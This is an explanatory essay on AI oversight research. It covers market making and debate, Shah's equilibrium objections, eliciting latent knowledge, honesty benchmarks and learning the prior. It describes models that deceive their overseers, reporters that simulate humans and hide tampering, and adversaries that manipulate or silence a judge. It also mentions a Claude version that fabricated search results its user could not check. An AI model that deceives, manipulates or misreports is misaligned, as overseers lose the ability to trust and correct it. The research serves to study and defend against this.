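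### Quoting the predictor

Hubinger replied that the adversary doesn't need every addition if it can quote the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. This is why he amended the algorithm to let the adversary ask the predictor anything. In the summing example, the judge would accept arguments of only two forms:

1. The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
2. The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

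Suppose the adversary can't write any acceptable argument that would move the prediction. Then the predictor must be right about every list of one number, because otherwise the adversary could correct it with an argument of the first form. Now suppose the predictor is right about all lists shorter than n. For a list of n numbers, the only acceptable argument quotes the predictor's answers for the two halves. Those answers are right, and the judge can check that they add up to z, so the adversary can argue only for the correct sum. If the predictor gave any other answer, the adversary could move the prediction, so the predictor must be right about lists of n numbers too. By induction, it is right about lists of every length.

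For the eight numbers, the adversary quotes 17 and 13, and the judge adds them. The judge would also need only one addition for a list of a million numbers. A fully trained predictor would give the right total before the adversary wrote anything.

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended this to computation in general. He modelled the judge as a program that can solve any problem in P, the problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly. A scheme reaches a class of problems if the judge has some way of judging under which every optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly, even if the judge can't verify the answers.

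The proof goes through a program one step at a time. To find out whether the program will end in yes or no, the judge accepts an argument that gives its next state, which she can check, and then quotes the predictor's answer for the program starting from that state. Each quoted question is one step nearer the end, so the induction works as it did for shorter lists.

A long-running program may use more memory than the judge can read. One solution is to let arguments contain pointers, which refer to a text of any length without reproducing it. Hubinger showed that with pointers, market making can settle any yes-or-no question that some program is certain to answer. Without them, the adversary can quote the predictor's answer about one memory cell at one step of the program. Step numbers are short even when the computation is long (step one billion takes ten digits to write), so the judge can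 still follow arguments about computations exponentially longer than anything she could read.

Hubinger updated the list of results in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). The relevant entries are:

| Scheme | Class it reaches | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the judge | P | Problems the judge can already solve |
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems that need modest memory and any amount of time |
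| Market making, quoting the predictor | EXP | Problems that a computer can solve in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time |
| Market making, quoting the predictor and using pointers | R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program is certain to settle |

Each class contains the ones above it. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme might reach further than its entry.

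The table, which seems to reverse Shah's ranking, describes models at their optimum. One commenter on the complexity post argued that nobody can build these models, because no physical machine can solve problems outside P. If so, an argument that the optimal model is safe doesn't establish that the model a laboratory trains is safe. The reply was that knowing what training aims at is still useful, just as people have more trust in a learning algorithm that provably converges in ideal conditions.

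The judge isn't much like a program in P either. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, but a human judge has a fixed number of hours. A person can solve a small puzzle from a class that is hard in general, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, although that problem is in P. I think the proofs are best treated as analogies that mainly show how much depends on whether the judge can rely on what the adversary quotes.

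### Quotes that support each other

In response to the induction proof, Shah argued that the judge now has to trust the predictor on questions she can't check. Early in training, the predictor will get many of them wrong. The adversary can quote a wrong answer, and the judge's verdict will then train the predictor as if that answer were right.

In the worst case, the wrong answers support each other. Suppose the predictor answers that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. The adversary can defend the first answer by quoting the second, and the second by quoting the first. The judge can check that each equation is a correct rearrangement of the other. Shah asked readers to imagine much longer equations, in which the judge can follow the algebra but can't work out the total. No argument of this form will change the predictor's answers, so it can keep giving 2 and 8 indefinitely.

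The summing proof avoids such circular arguments because half a list is always shorter than the whole list. A program's next state is likewise one step nearer the end. But it is much harder to say which questions are simpler than "Is this research plan safe?" A supervisor might answer yes because the team is competent, then judge the team competent because its plans are good.

Hubinger replied that in theory a judge could insist on ever-smaller questions for anything a computer can settle. Shah agreed but doubted that a human judge would manage this in practice. Hubinger also suggested that the trainers follow up some of the quoted answers by running the whole procedure on the smaller questions. Shah thought it plausible that in practice some other argument would always break the circle. For example, an adversary could try to move the predictor off 8 − 5 = 2 by counting on eight fingers.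 A true claim usually has many lines of support, and Shah thought it unlikely that they would all fail in the same way, but he wasn't sure and wanted to see experiments. Hubinger agreed that experiments would help.

Another commenter thought that correct answers would spread from simple questions to harder ones during training. If the judge knows that a partly trained predictor is more reliable on simple questions, she should prefer an argument that builds up from them, such as "the last number is 12, the predictor gives 143 for the rest, and 143 + 12 = 155", to one that takes a longer list and subtracts. The commenter conceded that this is less natural outside computation, where there may be no obvious simpler cases.

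Errors can build up even without circles. One participant in the thread pointed out that the induction assumes the predictor is right about every smaller question, when a real model is right only some of the time. Suppose each shorter list the predictor has to answer for adds an independent 1% chance of a mistake, and mistakes never cancel. A list of eight numbers rests on 14 shorter lists, counting single numbers, so the quoted sum is right 87% of the time. For 64 numbers it is right 28% of the time, and for 1,024 numbers about once in a billion. When the quoted sum is wrong, the predictor would score better by matching it than by giving the right one.

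Debate handles circular arguments somewhat better, because the transcript contains the whole path and an opponent can point to a loop. This fails if the loop is longer than the debate. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a stalemate rather than a win for the dishonest side. One commenter proposed deducting part of a debater's score whenever they ask to go deeper into a disputed claim, and having the judge ignore claims that remain in dispute. An honest debater would regain the lost points if their argument reached something checkable, while a debater arguing in circles would never reach anything checkable and would keep losing points.

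### The coin-flip example

Shah also doubted that training would take the predictor to the stable point Hubinger describes. Suppose someone flips 10,000 coins and 5,100 land heads. The predictor and the adversary can see every coin, but the judge sees only one coin per argument and hears ten arguments. She estimates the number of heads by counting the heads she has seen and assuming half of the remaining coins are heads.

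Suppose the adversary reveals a random new coin in each of ten rounds. Each head raises the judge's estimate by 0.5 and each tail lowers it by 0.5. The predictor has the true answer, 5,100 heads, but its job is to forecast the judge's estimate, so it opens at 5,000.1. Each head raises its forecast by 0.49 and each tail lowers it by 0.51. The adversary earns about 0.5 per round, or about 5 in total, while the forecast stays about 100 heads from the true answer.

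Hubinger would like training to end with a predictor that gives 5,100 at the start and never changes its prediction, but the adversary would then earn nothing. An adversary that shows random coins earns more, so Shah thought it would have a reason to avoid this result. He suspected that if there were few enough coins to show them all, the adversary would sometimes output nothing to keep the predictor uncertain.

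Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in the sense he needs, because a myopic adversary takes the current predictor as given and picks whichever text moves it furthest. An adversary that randomizes because the predictor will have learned to expect randomness is considering how its own habits have shaped the predictor. Hubinger compared this to the difference between causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and some rival theories, which also consider what follows from being the kind of agent that would take it. He insists on causal reasoning because a model that reasons the other way could be deceptive even if its goal is myopic.

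Shah asked how anyone would train such a model. Hubinger suggested starting with a method that doesn't reward planning ahead, such as a policy gradient, which makes an action more likely when it has led to more reward than usual. He would then add the checks for myopia described earlier. He said the method alone guarantees nothing and only avoids pushing the model in the wrong direction.

Shah guessed that the predictor in the coin example wouldn't end up reporting the truth, even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. He thought one could prove that debate training reaches its equilibrium, because debate is a zero-sum game. Market making isn't a game in this sense. The adversary's texts change what it will see in the next round, but the scheme requires the adversary to ignore that.

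### One coin

The problem arises with just one coin, even when the adversary takes the predictor as given. Suppose the coin lands heads. The judge starts with a 50% belief in heads, and the adversary has one round, in which it can show her the coin or say nothing.

| Adversary's habit | Predictor's opening forecast | Reward for showing the coin | Reward for saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the coin | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
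| Shows it half the time | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Never shows it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

If the adversary always shows the coin, the predictor learns to open with a forecast of 1. Silence then scores better for the adversary, because it leaves the judge at 0.5. As the adversary stays silent more often, the predictor lowers its opening forecast, until showing the coin scores better again. The two choices score equally only when the adversary shows the coin half the time. The predictor then opens at 0.75, although it can see that the coin landed heads.

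The example has no pure equilibrium, meaning no stable point where neither model randomizes. Shah thought this would be common. It happens whenever the adversary can find, for every answer the judge might reach, including the true one, something that would lead her to a different answer. He suspected that any stable point would require randomizing, so the predictor would give the true answer only some of the time.

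More rounds help in this example only because a single piece of evidence settles the question and nothing can undo it. With ten rounds, the adversary has ten chances to show the coin, so the same reasoning gives an opening forecast of 0.9995. But a policy gradient may keep circling the balance point instead of converging to it.

When a later argument can undo an earlier one, the result depends on whether it fits in the transcript. Suppose 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. The adversary tells the judge that it picked two of them at random, got 20 and 30, and so expects a total of about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest. Hubinger argued that if a later text can undo the effect, the predictor will learn to ignore the trick and the adversary will no longer gain from it. Shah replied that this requires every necessary counterargument to fit in the transcript. Hubinger answered that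 the adversary could quote the predictor's view that the judge shouldn't be convinced, which again requires the judge to trust the predictor.

Shah accepted that a judge with a better rule could also avoid the coin problem, but thought it unreasonable to expect her to discover such a rule for every question. He wrote in his published opinion of the scheme that training probably wouldn't reach the intended equilibrium unless the human guided it there very specifically.

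The wider question of when oversight schemes have desirable equilibria remains open. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists it among the questions for researchers to answer.

### A belief that no longer changes

Even if training settled perfectly, the predictor would only forecast what the judge believes once she stops changing her mind. Shah credited a commenter called Ofer with the point that this belief may be wrong. The judge might stop because a text has manipulated her, or because nobody in the process knows enough.

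One commenter asked what would happen if the judge were an educated person in 1690 and the question were whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for more than three centuries without settling it, and they still don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote or what stops harmful ideas from spreading where speech is free. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor will forecast what the 1690 judge would think after that many arguments. The commenter thought the judge's view at that point could be close to random, since it would mostly depend on the judge's background and psychology. This would do less harm if the judge stayed uncertain, but most people find that difficult.

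Hubinger intended a different stopping rule, in which the rounds continue until the predictions converge. On some questions that could take too long for training. The commenter suggested leaving those questions out and hoping that the predictor would generalize to them. The predictor would then learn only from questions that judges settle fairly quickly, but a supervisor would most want its help with the questions that take longer.

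Hubinger said he couldn't predict what the model would do on such questions, because the answer depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet. When he reasoned about the simplest model that would fit the training data, he generally expected a deceptive model, or at least not the intended one. If the model really were trying to forecast the judge, he guessed that it would average over different numbers of rounds instead of stopping at a fixed number. He preferred to put off hard-to-reverse decisions while people are still working things out.

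He also said that he didn't hold very strongly to his argument that market making should reach better conclusions than debate.

### Experiments with language models

Few experiments have been done on market making, and none tests these objections directly. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small version for a course project on AI alignment and showed that open-weight language models could play the two roles. Holmes had not yet implemented the training steps, and said that the project did not go far enough to evaluate whether the proposal works.

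Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, also without training. They used the same model as predictor and adversary. The predictor answered a yes-or-no question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The adversary then wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible, and the predictor answered again. The exchange continued until the predictor had answered ten times or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

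Gho and colleagues used no judge and compared the predictor's last answer with the correct one in the dataset, so the predictor was revising its own answer, not forecasting a judge's. The baseline was the predictor's first answer, given before it had read any arguments.

The questions came from five sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples covers dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge. The other two sets are parts of the ETHICS dataset, one on basic moral intuitions and one on justice. One of the moral questions was whether it is wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each family of models.

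| Question set | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied a lot around the averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and 20 of those involved models outside the Qwen family. The largest open-weight GPT model, gpt-oss-120B, got worse on four of the five sets. Llama's average gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from the 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points. The other three Llama models gained about one point on average.

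Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen models fit this pattern. Their average gain across the five sets rises from about zero at 0.6 billion parameters to 14 points at 8 billion, then falls to between 4 and 8 points for the larger models. The Llama and GPT-4.1 models don't fit it, since the largest Llama model and the smallest GPT-4.1 model gained most.

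It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from market making. Models often improve on their first answer when they reconsider it, and there was no comparison with a model that reconsidered without an adversary. The stopping rule is loose too, since a predictor that answers 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45 counts as settled even though its favored answer has switched twice. The adversary was told not to make anything up, so the results don't show what happens when an adversary lies. Gho and colleagues list market making's robustness to deceptive models as unexplored.

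The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but it doesn't describe how the debates were run or include a table of their results. It calls market making consistently more accurate in one place and equivalent or superior in another, and adds that debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own baseline. This is too little evidence to conclude that market making is the better scheme, even for these questions.

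A benchmark for comparing oversight schemes might have helped answer this question, but market making hasn't been tested on it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, mention Hubinger's proposal but test only debate, a judge who hears one side, a judge who can also question that side, and a judge who hears nothing. They used 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

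Their benchmark is still useful here because it measures something other than accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of these problems, so someone who believed whatever it said would look like an excellent judge while providing no oversight. The gains Gho and colleagues found have a similar weakness, since the models had no particular reason to mislead.

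Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much higher a model scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If the judge gives 80% to the answer of a truthful model and 60% to the answer of a lying one, the difference in log score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Their experiment used a Brier version of the measure, which has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 when the judge heard nothing and 1.23 when the judge heard one side. Letting the judge question that side lowered the score to between 0.28 and 0.37.

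Researchers could test market making in much the same way, by instructing one adversary to write only true texts and another to mislead, then comparing how far each moves a trained predictor. Shah's coin example would take even less work to test, and he said at the time that he might write some simple code to try it.

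## Does knowledge that cannot be argued reach the overseer?

With enough rounds, an adversary could show the judge every coin in Shah's example, but more rounds don't help when a model can't argue for what it knows. A model that has learned from thousands of cases may be able to predict what is about to happen without having any argument or evidence to show her. Whether such knowledge reaches her depends on what the trainers score the model against.

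### A forecast nobody can defend

Suppose a model trained on vibration recordings from several thousand gearboxes correctly gives one gearbox at a wind farm a 90% chance of failing within a month. The engineer, who is the judge, starts at 50%. An adversary can tell her that this gearbox's recording resembles others that came before failures, but she can't hear the resemblance, and neither this nor anything else it writes changes her estimate.

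The table gives the expected log loss for three possible reports. This is the negative of the log score, so lower is better.

| Reported chance of failure | Loss against the engineer's final belief (0.5) | Loss against what happens (true chance 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.33 |

Each step toward the model's own estimate worsens its score under market making (middle column) and improves it under outcome scoring (last column), so only outcome scoring rewards the model for using its intuition.

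The forecast affects what the engineer does. Suppose replacing the gearbox now costs $60,000 and a breakdown costs $100,000. At 50%, she expects to lose $50,000 by waiting, so she waits. Her real expected loss is $90,000, so the forecast has cost the farm $30,000 on average. She can't notice the error, because a model that knows nothing about gearboxes would also report 50%.

Market making does reward the predictor for its intuitions about how engineers react to reports, but she wanted to know about the gearbox.

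### Deferring to a track record

The engineer doesn't have to understand a forecast to trust it. Suppose the adversary shows her a log of 200 earlier gearboxes that a forecaster gave a 90% chance of failure, and 181 of them failed. She can check the log herself. If only 80% of such gearboxes failed, 181 or more failures out of 200 would come up less than once in a thousand tries. She moves her estimate to 90%, and the two columns of the table become identical. The predictor now does best by reporting 0.9, even though nobody has explained anything about vibrations.

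This is a good reply, but it works only if someone has already scored the forecaster against events. A predictor trained on the engineer's beliefs has been reporting 50% for gearboxes like this one, so it has no useful track record. She can't just defer to that predictor either, because if she adopts whatever number it gives, every number matches her belief and the score no longer favors an honest report. The track record has to come from outcome scoring, and market making can at most pass it on to her.

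Deference also assumes that the questions with known answers resemble the ones without. That assumption is safe enough for another gearbox of the same make on the same hill, less safe for a new design, and much less safe for whether a new lubricant will do harm over twenty years. The best human and AI forecasters have excellent records on ordinary public events, but they have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, as the forecasting results showed.

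Those forecasters were simply wrong, but a model could also work out the right answer to a new question and report something else. The engineer could not detect this from its record, because reporting the truth was also the way to get a good score on every question she could check.

### Inaccessible information

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' motion many days ahead. The network may have learned something equivalent to the law of gravity, but its users get only predicted positions from it.

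Christiano calls knowledge of this kind inaccessible information. Under his informal definition, people can access a piece of information in two ways. They can check it directly, with the help of other accessible information. Or they can get it for free, because the simplest model that gives them something checkable also gives them this. Whatever they can't reach by some combination of the two is inaccessible. He offers pairs of questions as likely examples:

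| Probably accessible | Probably inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What is on my bank statement? | How much money do I really have? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does this part have damage that is hard to see? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

The wind farm's forecast belongs in the left column because the engineer can score it after a month. If she wants to know whether a bearing is cracked, but nobody will ever open the gearbox to check, she has no outcome to score. The last row covers debate and market making, which both train models on what convinces a judge.

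Christiano wasn't sure where long-range forecasts belong. Nobody can check a fifty-year forecast in time to train on it, so people can get one only if a model that predicts the near future well also predicts the distant future well. He called that kind of transfer "dicey".

An overseer who picks plans only by forecasts of measurable results risks missing harms that those measurements don't capture, and a competitor that takes everything into account could outperform her. Christiano gives the example of a company that makes every decision by running A/B tests on metrics it can easily measure. The tests would all look fine while its code became impossible to maintain, its customers lost their goodwill and good people stopped applying for jobs.

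### Honest reporting and human simulation

A trainer could try to get inaccessible information from a model by training it to answer every question that people can answer reliably, and hoping that it will answer the rest just as honestly. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano describes what success would look like. An AI that buys a stock because it expects a merger would tell its owner about the merger, and if it expects the merger because it has inferred that the two companies' executives have been in talks for a month, it would tell its owner about the talks too. Based on his conversations with machine learning researchers, he thinks a large share of the optimists about alignment expect some version of this to work once models are smart enough.

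He worries that a model that predicts human answers would give the same answers in training as an honest one. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes a model that watches a few days of video and answers questions about what will happen next. People write the training answers after watching the later footage. Suppose the model can predict that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow. An honest model would report the blackmail if asked. A model that predicts human answers will leave it out if the people watching the footage would miss it.

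*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem in which an AI runs the locks and defenses of a vault that contains a diamond. Its prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video also looks good if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the prediction model must have taken the tampering into account.

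The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a part that uses the prediction model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Trainers teach it with simple scenarios where people can be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator converts the prediction model's picture of the world into human terms. If the prediction model tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

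The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the reporters' answers about the diamond in two situations with exactly the same video:

| What happened | What the video shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
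| The diamond is gone | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | No |

Both reporters give the same answers to the training questions, so an overseer cannot use a track record on those questions to tell which one she has. If she starts at even odds, she is still at even odds after ten thousand correct answers, because either reporter would have given them.

Human mistakes favor the simulator. Suppose people write 1,000 training answers and get ten wrong. Training penalizes the translator for answering those ten questions correctly, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

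This comparison is awkward for market making because its predictor is a human simulator by design, although the human it simulates has read everything the adversary could write. In the vault example, an adversary that knew about the tampering could tell the human. But if it had no evidence she could check, she would have no more reason to believe it than the engineer had to believe the vibration model, and the predictor would keep forecasting that she thinks the diamond is safe.

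Outcome scoring does badly for a different reason, because a forecast of the video can be correct even when the diamond is gone. The vault's prediction model is already trained on outcomes and forecasts the video very well. The overseer could install more cameras and score forecasts of their footage too. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because the AI would then search for plans that fool each new sensor.

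### Making the honest answer easier to learn

Training tends to find simple solutions, so it matters which reporter is simpler. Christiano illustrates this in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* by counting the bits needed to describe each model. Suppose both share a model of the world that takes a trillion bits. A good enough model of the world already contains people, so the human simulator needs only another 1,000 bits to locate them and predict their answers. An honest reporter needs rules for translating the model's concepts into ordinary language, which might take 10,000 bits. The human simulator is then simpler by 9,000 bits.

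His proposed remedy is to learn both ways of answering and use each to help specify the other:

1. Fill in half of the world model and both ways of answering, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the other half, but accept only versions in which the two ways of answering agree on the training questions. Very few imaginary populations of humans would happen to use language exactly as the honest rules do, so this condition rules out nearly everything. It saves about 10,000 bits, which brings the cost of this step down to N/2 − 10,000.

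The total is N + 1,000, the same as for the human simulator alone, because the 10,000 bits used for language shorten the description of the people who speak it by the same amount. But this only removes the simulator's advantage. To favor honesty, Christiano would add some questions that people usually get wrong, with answers from a slower and more careful process. A model that simulated the usual answers would then lose points.

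A model could still learn to simulate the careful process. Christiano estimates that this would be more complex than the honest combination, but he admits that his estimate depends on a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of later work with him, describes many problems with the proposal and ways to fix some of them.

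The Alignment Research Center describes a simpler idea based on the vault table. The translator's answers vary more than the simulator's, because they depend on what happened as well as on what the video shows. Trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict from the video. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers for no good reason.

### Testing whether honesty carries over

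*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposes a test of this. Trainers start with a language model pretrained on a lot of English and French text but few translations. They train it to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the meanings of words, which they can look up. They then ask it about tone, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad. The model must know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. Bilingual speakers supply answers only on grammar and word meanings during training, then evaluate the model's answers on tone to see whether it reports what it knows.

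He guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone wouldn't be enough, but he was more hopeful about also rewarding plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can reject "*en colère* means angry" as an answer to a question about tone, even if she can't tell which of two sensible answers is correct. Rewarding plausibility therefore leaves models that tell the truth and models that make things up convincingly. Since the model already has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth everywhere might be the easiest thing to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

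Even a success would leave some doubt, because the model may have learned the right habit from its training data, which will contain many honest discussions of French sentences and very few convincing fake ones. But the data can't contain correct answers to questions that no human has answered. Christiano therefore suggested also testing a model that plays a game such as StarCraft and was trained on no text about it.

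More recent experiments have mostly tested the easier question of whether models say what they believe when the experimenters know the answer. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* (2025) introduced MASK, a set of more than 1,000 scenarios that separates honesty from accuracy. For example, a model is lying if it gives the right capital of Australia in a neutral conversation and a different one under pressure, but it is honest, though inaccurate, if it sincerely gives the wrong one. Larger models were not necessarily more honest, which counts against the hope that scale alone will make models report honestly.

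In 2026, researchers at Anthropic collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families, using MASK scenarios and other situations. Under pressure, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally. They also made up reasoning, denied having abilities and changed their answers to please the user.

Training can reduce this kind of lying. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested methods on models that state things they believe to be false. The methods that worked best were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. The success of fine-tuning on general examples is a little encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn honesty in some situations and apply it in others.

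None of these three projects answers Christiano's question. The researchers chose lies they could recognize, so the results are about questions people can check. MASK also treats a model's neutral answer as its belief. The human simulator in the vault is wrong only when the camera is wrong, and it would pass MASK's test even then, because it says the diamond is safe both in a neutral conversation and under pressure.

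Models sometimes lie because nobody can check. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify. But this one incident doesn't show how often honesty learned on checkable questions fails to carry over to uncheckable ones.

### Learning the prior

If arguments are too long and honest reporting may not transfer, the overseer could try to make the model's generalization trustworthy. Barnes and Christiano reached this idea through the obfuscated arguments problem. They believe many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough to check. Unless someone finds a class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot the flaws, people will have to trust what models learn from data. The approach they named is learning the prior, which Christiano had proposed earlier.

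A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data, and it determines which explanation they prefer when several fit. Neural networks have a prior too, but it depends on incidental details of how people train them. This does little harm when new questions resemble the ones the network was trained on, but when they differ, it may extrapolate in a way no person would.

Learning the prior lets the network do the fitting and a human do the extrapolating. It looks for a text Z, a few pages of background assumptions, that makes this sum as large as possible:

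log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how likely a human thinks Z is before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability she would give to the actual answer y to an old question x if she assumed Z was true. The sum runs over all the old questions.

Here is an invented example. The wind farm has records of 100 gearboxes, and all those that failed had worn bearings and gray paint. The engineer considers three notes:

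| Note | Her prior | Log prior | Fit to 100 records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearings lead to failure | 0.1 | −2.3 | −10.5 | −12.8 |
| Gray paint leads to failure | 0.0001 | −9.2 | −10.5 | −19.7 |
| Nothing in the records predicts failure | 0.5 | −0.7 | −69.3 | −70.0 |

Assuming either of the top two notes, she would have put 90% on what happened in each record, so she can't use the records to choose between them. She favors bearings because it had the higher prior. The last note had the highest prior of all, but it fits the data so badly that it loses by a wide margin.

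The company then buys gearboxes with gray paint and new bearings. A network trained only on the old records might have learned to rely on paint color. Instead, the engineer makes forecasts for a random sample of the new gearboxes, assuming the note about bearings is true, and a network learns to imitate those forecasts and predicts the rest. The network never has to extrapolate from the old gearboxes because its training examples come from the new ones.

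This lets in some knowledge that nobody can argue for. A note that a hum near 40 hertz comes before failure could win even if nobody knew why and the engineer had no argument for it, provided it fitted the records and wasn't absurd.

It doesn't let in everything, though, because a few pages of notes can't hold what a large network learns from millions of recordings. Christiano proposed letting Z grow to the size of a library, with another model producing whichever part someone asks for. Two debaters could then quote passages from the library while arguing about what to predict if everything in it were true. He later moved away from very large texts, partly because of the obfuscated arguments problem. He came to think that a competitive Z would have to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network, which a human would somehow have to reason about. In the gearbox case, whatever the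 model uses to recognize a bad recording might not reduce to a hum at 40 hertz or to anything else that people have a word for.

The imitating network is also reliable only on average. One commenter imagined a model that answers normally except for a disastrous answer once in a very large number of questions. The model would probably give no disastrous answers during training and then give one in use. Christiano agreed that his proposal doesn't prevent this. It provides a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and without that, no amount of testing for rare failures would help.

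Irving, Shah and Hubinger took the idea further in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). The post links to *AI safety via market making*, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page lists the two together. Market making fits naturally into the scheme, since somebody has to estimate what a judge would conclude from a library she can't read. An adversary could quote the passages most likely to change her mind, and a predictor could forecast what she would believe once no further passage would change her view.

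If the library contained the note about the hum, the adversary at the wind farm could quote it and point out how well it fitted the old records. The engineer's estimate would move from 50% toward 90%, and the predictor's would move with it.

The engineer would still have trouble with evidence that matters only in combination. A loud hum, a cold night and a certain batch of oil might be a sign of failure only when all three occur together. *Notes on learning the prior*, which tries to explain issues Irving raised in the 2022 post, includes a comment about simplifying the problem with an n-way assumption, which means roughly that it is enough to consider n statements from the library at a time. If n is two, the engineer would miss the danger at the wind farm.

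According to the comment, safety would then require either that the probabilities calculated in this way be good enough for the available safety margins to cover whatever else the model has noticed, or that some method of eliciting latent knowledge work. Such a method would let trainers restrict the model to acting only on what is in the readable library, but they would again have to find out whether they had a direct translator or a human simulator.

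## Manipulation of the judge, the outcome and the score

A model can raise its score without knowing any more than before by changing what the score depends on. Unlike the weather, many of the things an overseer wants forecasts about react to forecasts. Judges react to arguments, and depositors withdraw their money when a newspaper says their bank is in trouble. An AI system that carries out a plan may also be able to tamper with the instruments that measure its success.

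### Texts that manipulate the judge

In market making, a false text can change the judge's mind just as a true one can. Hubinger's defense is that a later text or cross-examination will expose the lie, but this works only if the correction returns the judge fully to her earlier belief.

Suppose the adversary invents a laboratory report that raises a water company engineer's probability that a pipe coating is safe from 0.50 to 0.90. The next text proves that the report is fake, but it still influences her, and she ends at 0.60. The predictor has to forecast her belief, so it learns to predict 0.60. In the comments under *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger accepted that some false arguments may survive every counterargument.

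Cross-examination can show that the copy knew its text was false. But a true, harrowing story about a family poisoned by a different coating contains no lie to expose, and it may sway the engineer just as much.

Ofer, the commenter whom Shah had credited, described a text that keeps the judge from reading any correction to it. Suppose the adversary's first text persuades the engineer that the coating is dangerous and also warns that the remaining documents contain trade secrets that she could be sued for reading. She stops reading, with her belief at 0.05. The predictor forecasts this, so its prediction moves from 0.50 to 0.05 and stays there for every remaining round. The adversary earns 0.45 in one step, and because Hubinger requires it to be myopic, it has no reason to do anything else. Since the predictions have stopped changing, the procedure treats 0.05 as the belief that no further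 argument would change, but this is true only because she won't read any further arguments. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

The trainers could make the engineer read everything before she answers. That would deal with the lawsuit, but a first text claiming that a rival manufacturer wrote all the later ones would do nearly as much damage, because she would discount them. If the adversary can find one such text for each side, the predictor again has no stable forecast. When it forecasts 0.05, the adversary does best with the text that leaves her at 0.95, and when it forecasts 0.95, with the text that leaves her at 0.05. At the balance point, as in the one-coin example, the adversary uses each text half the time and the predictor opens at 0.50 whether or not the coating is safe.

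Outcome scoring avoids all of this as long as the event doesn't depend on what anybody believes about it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

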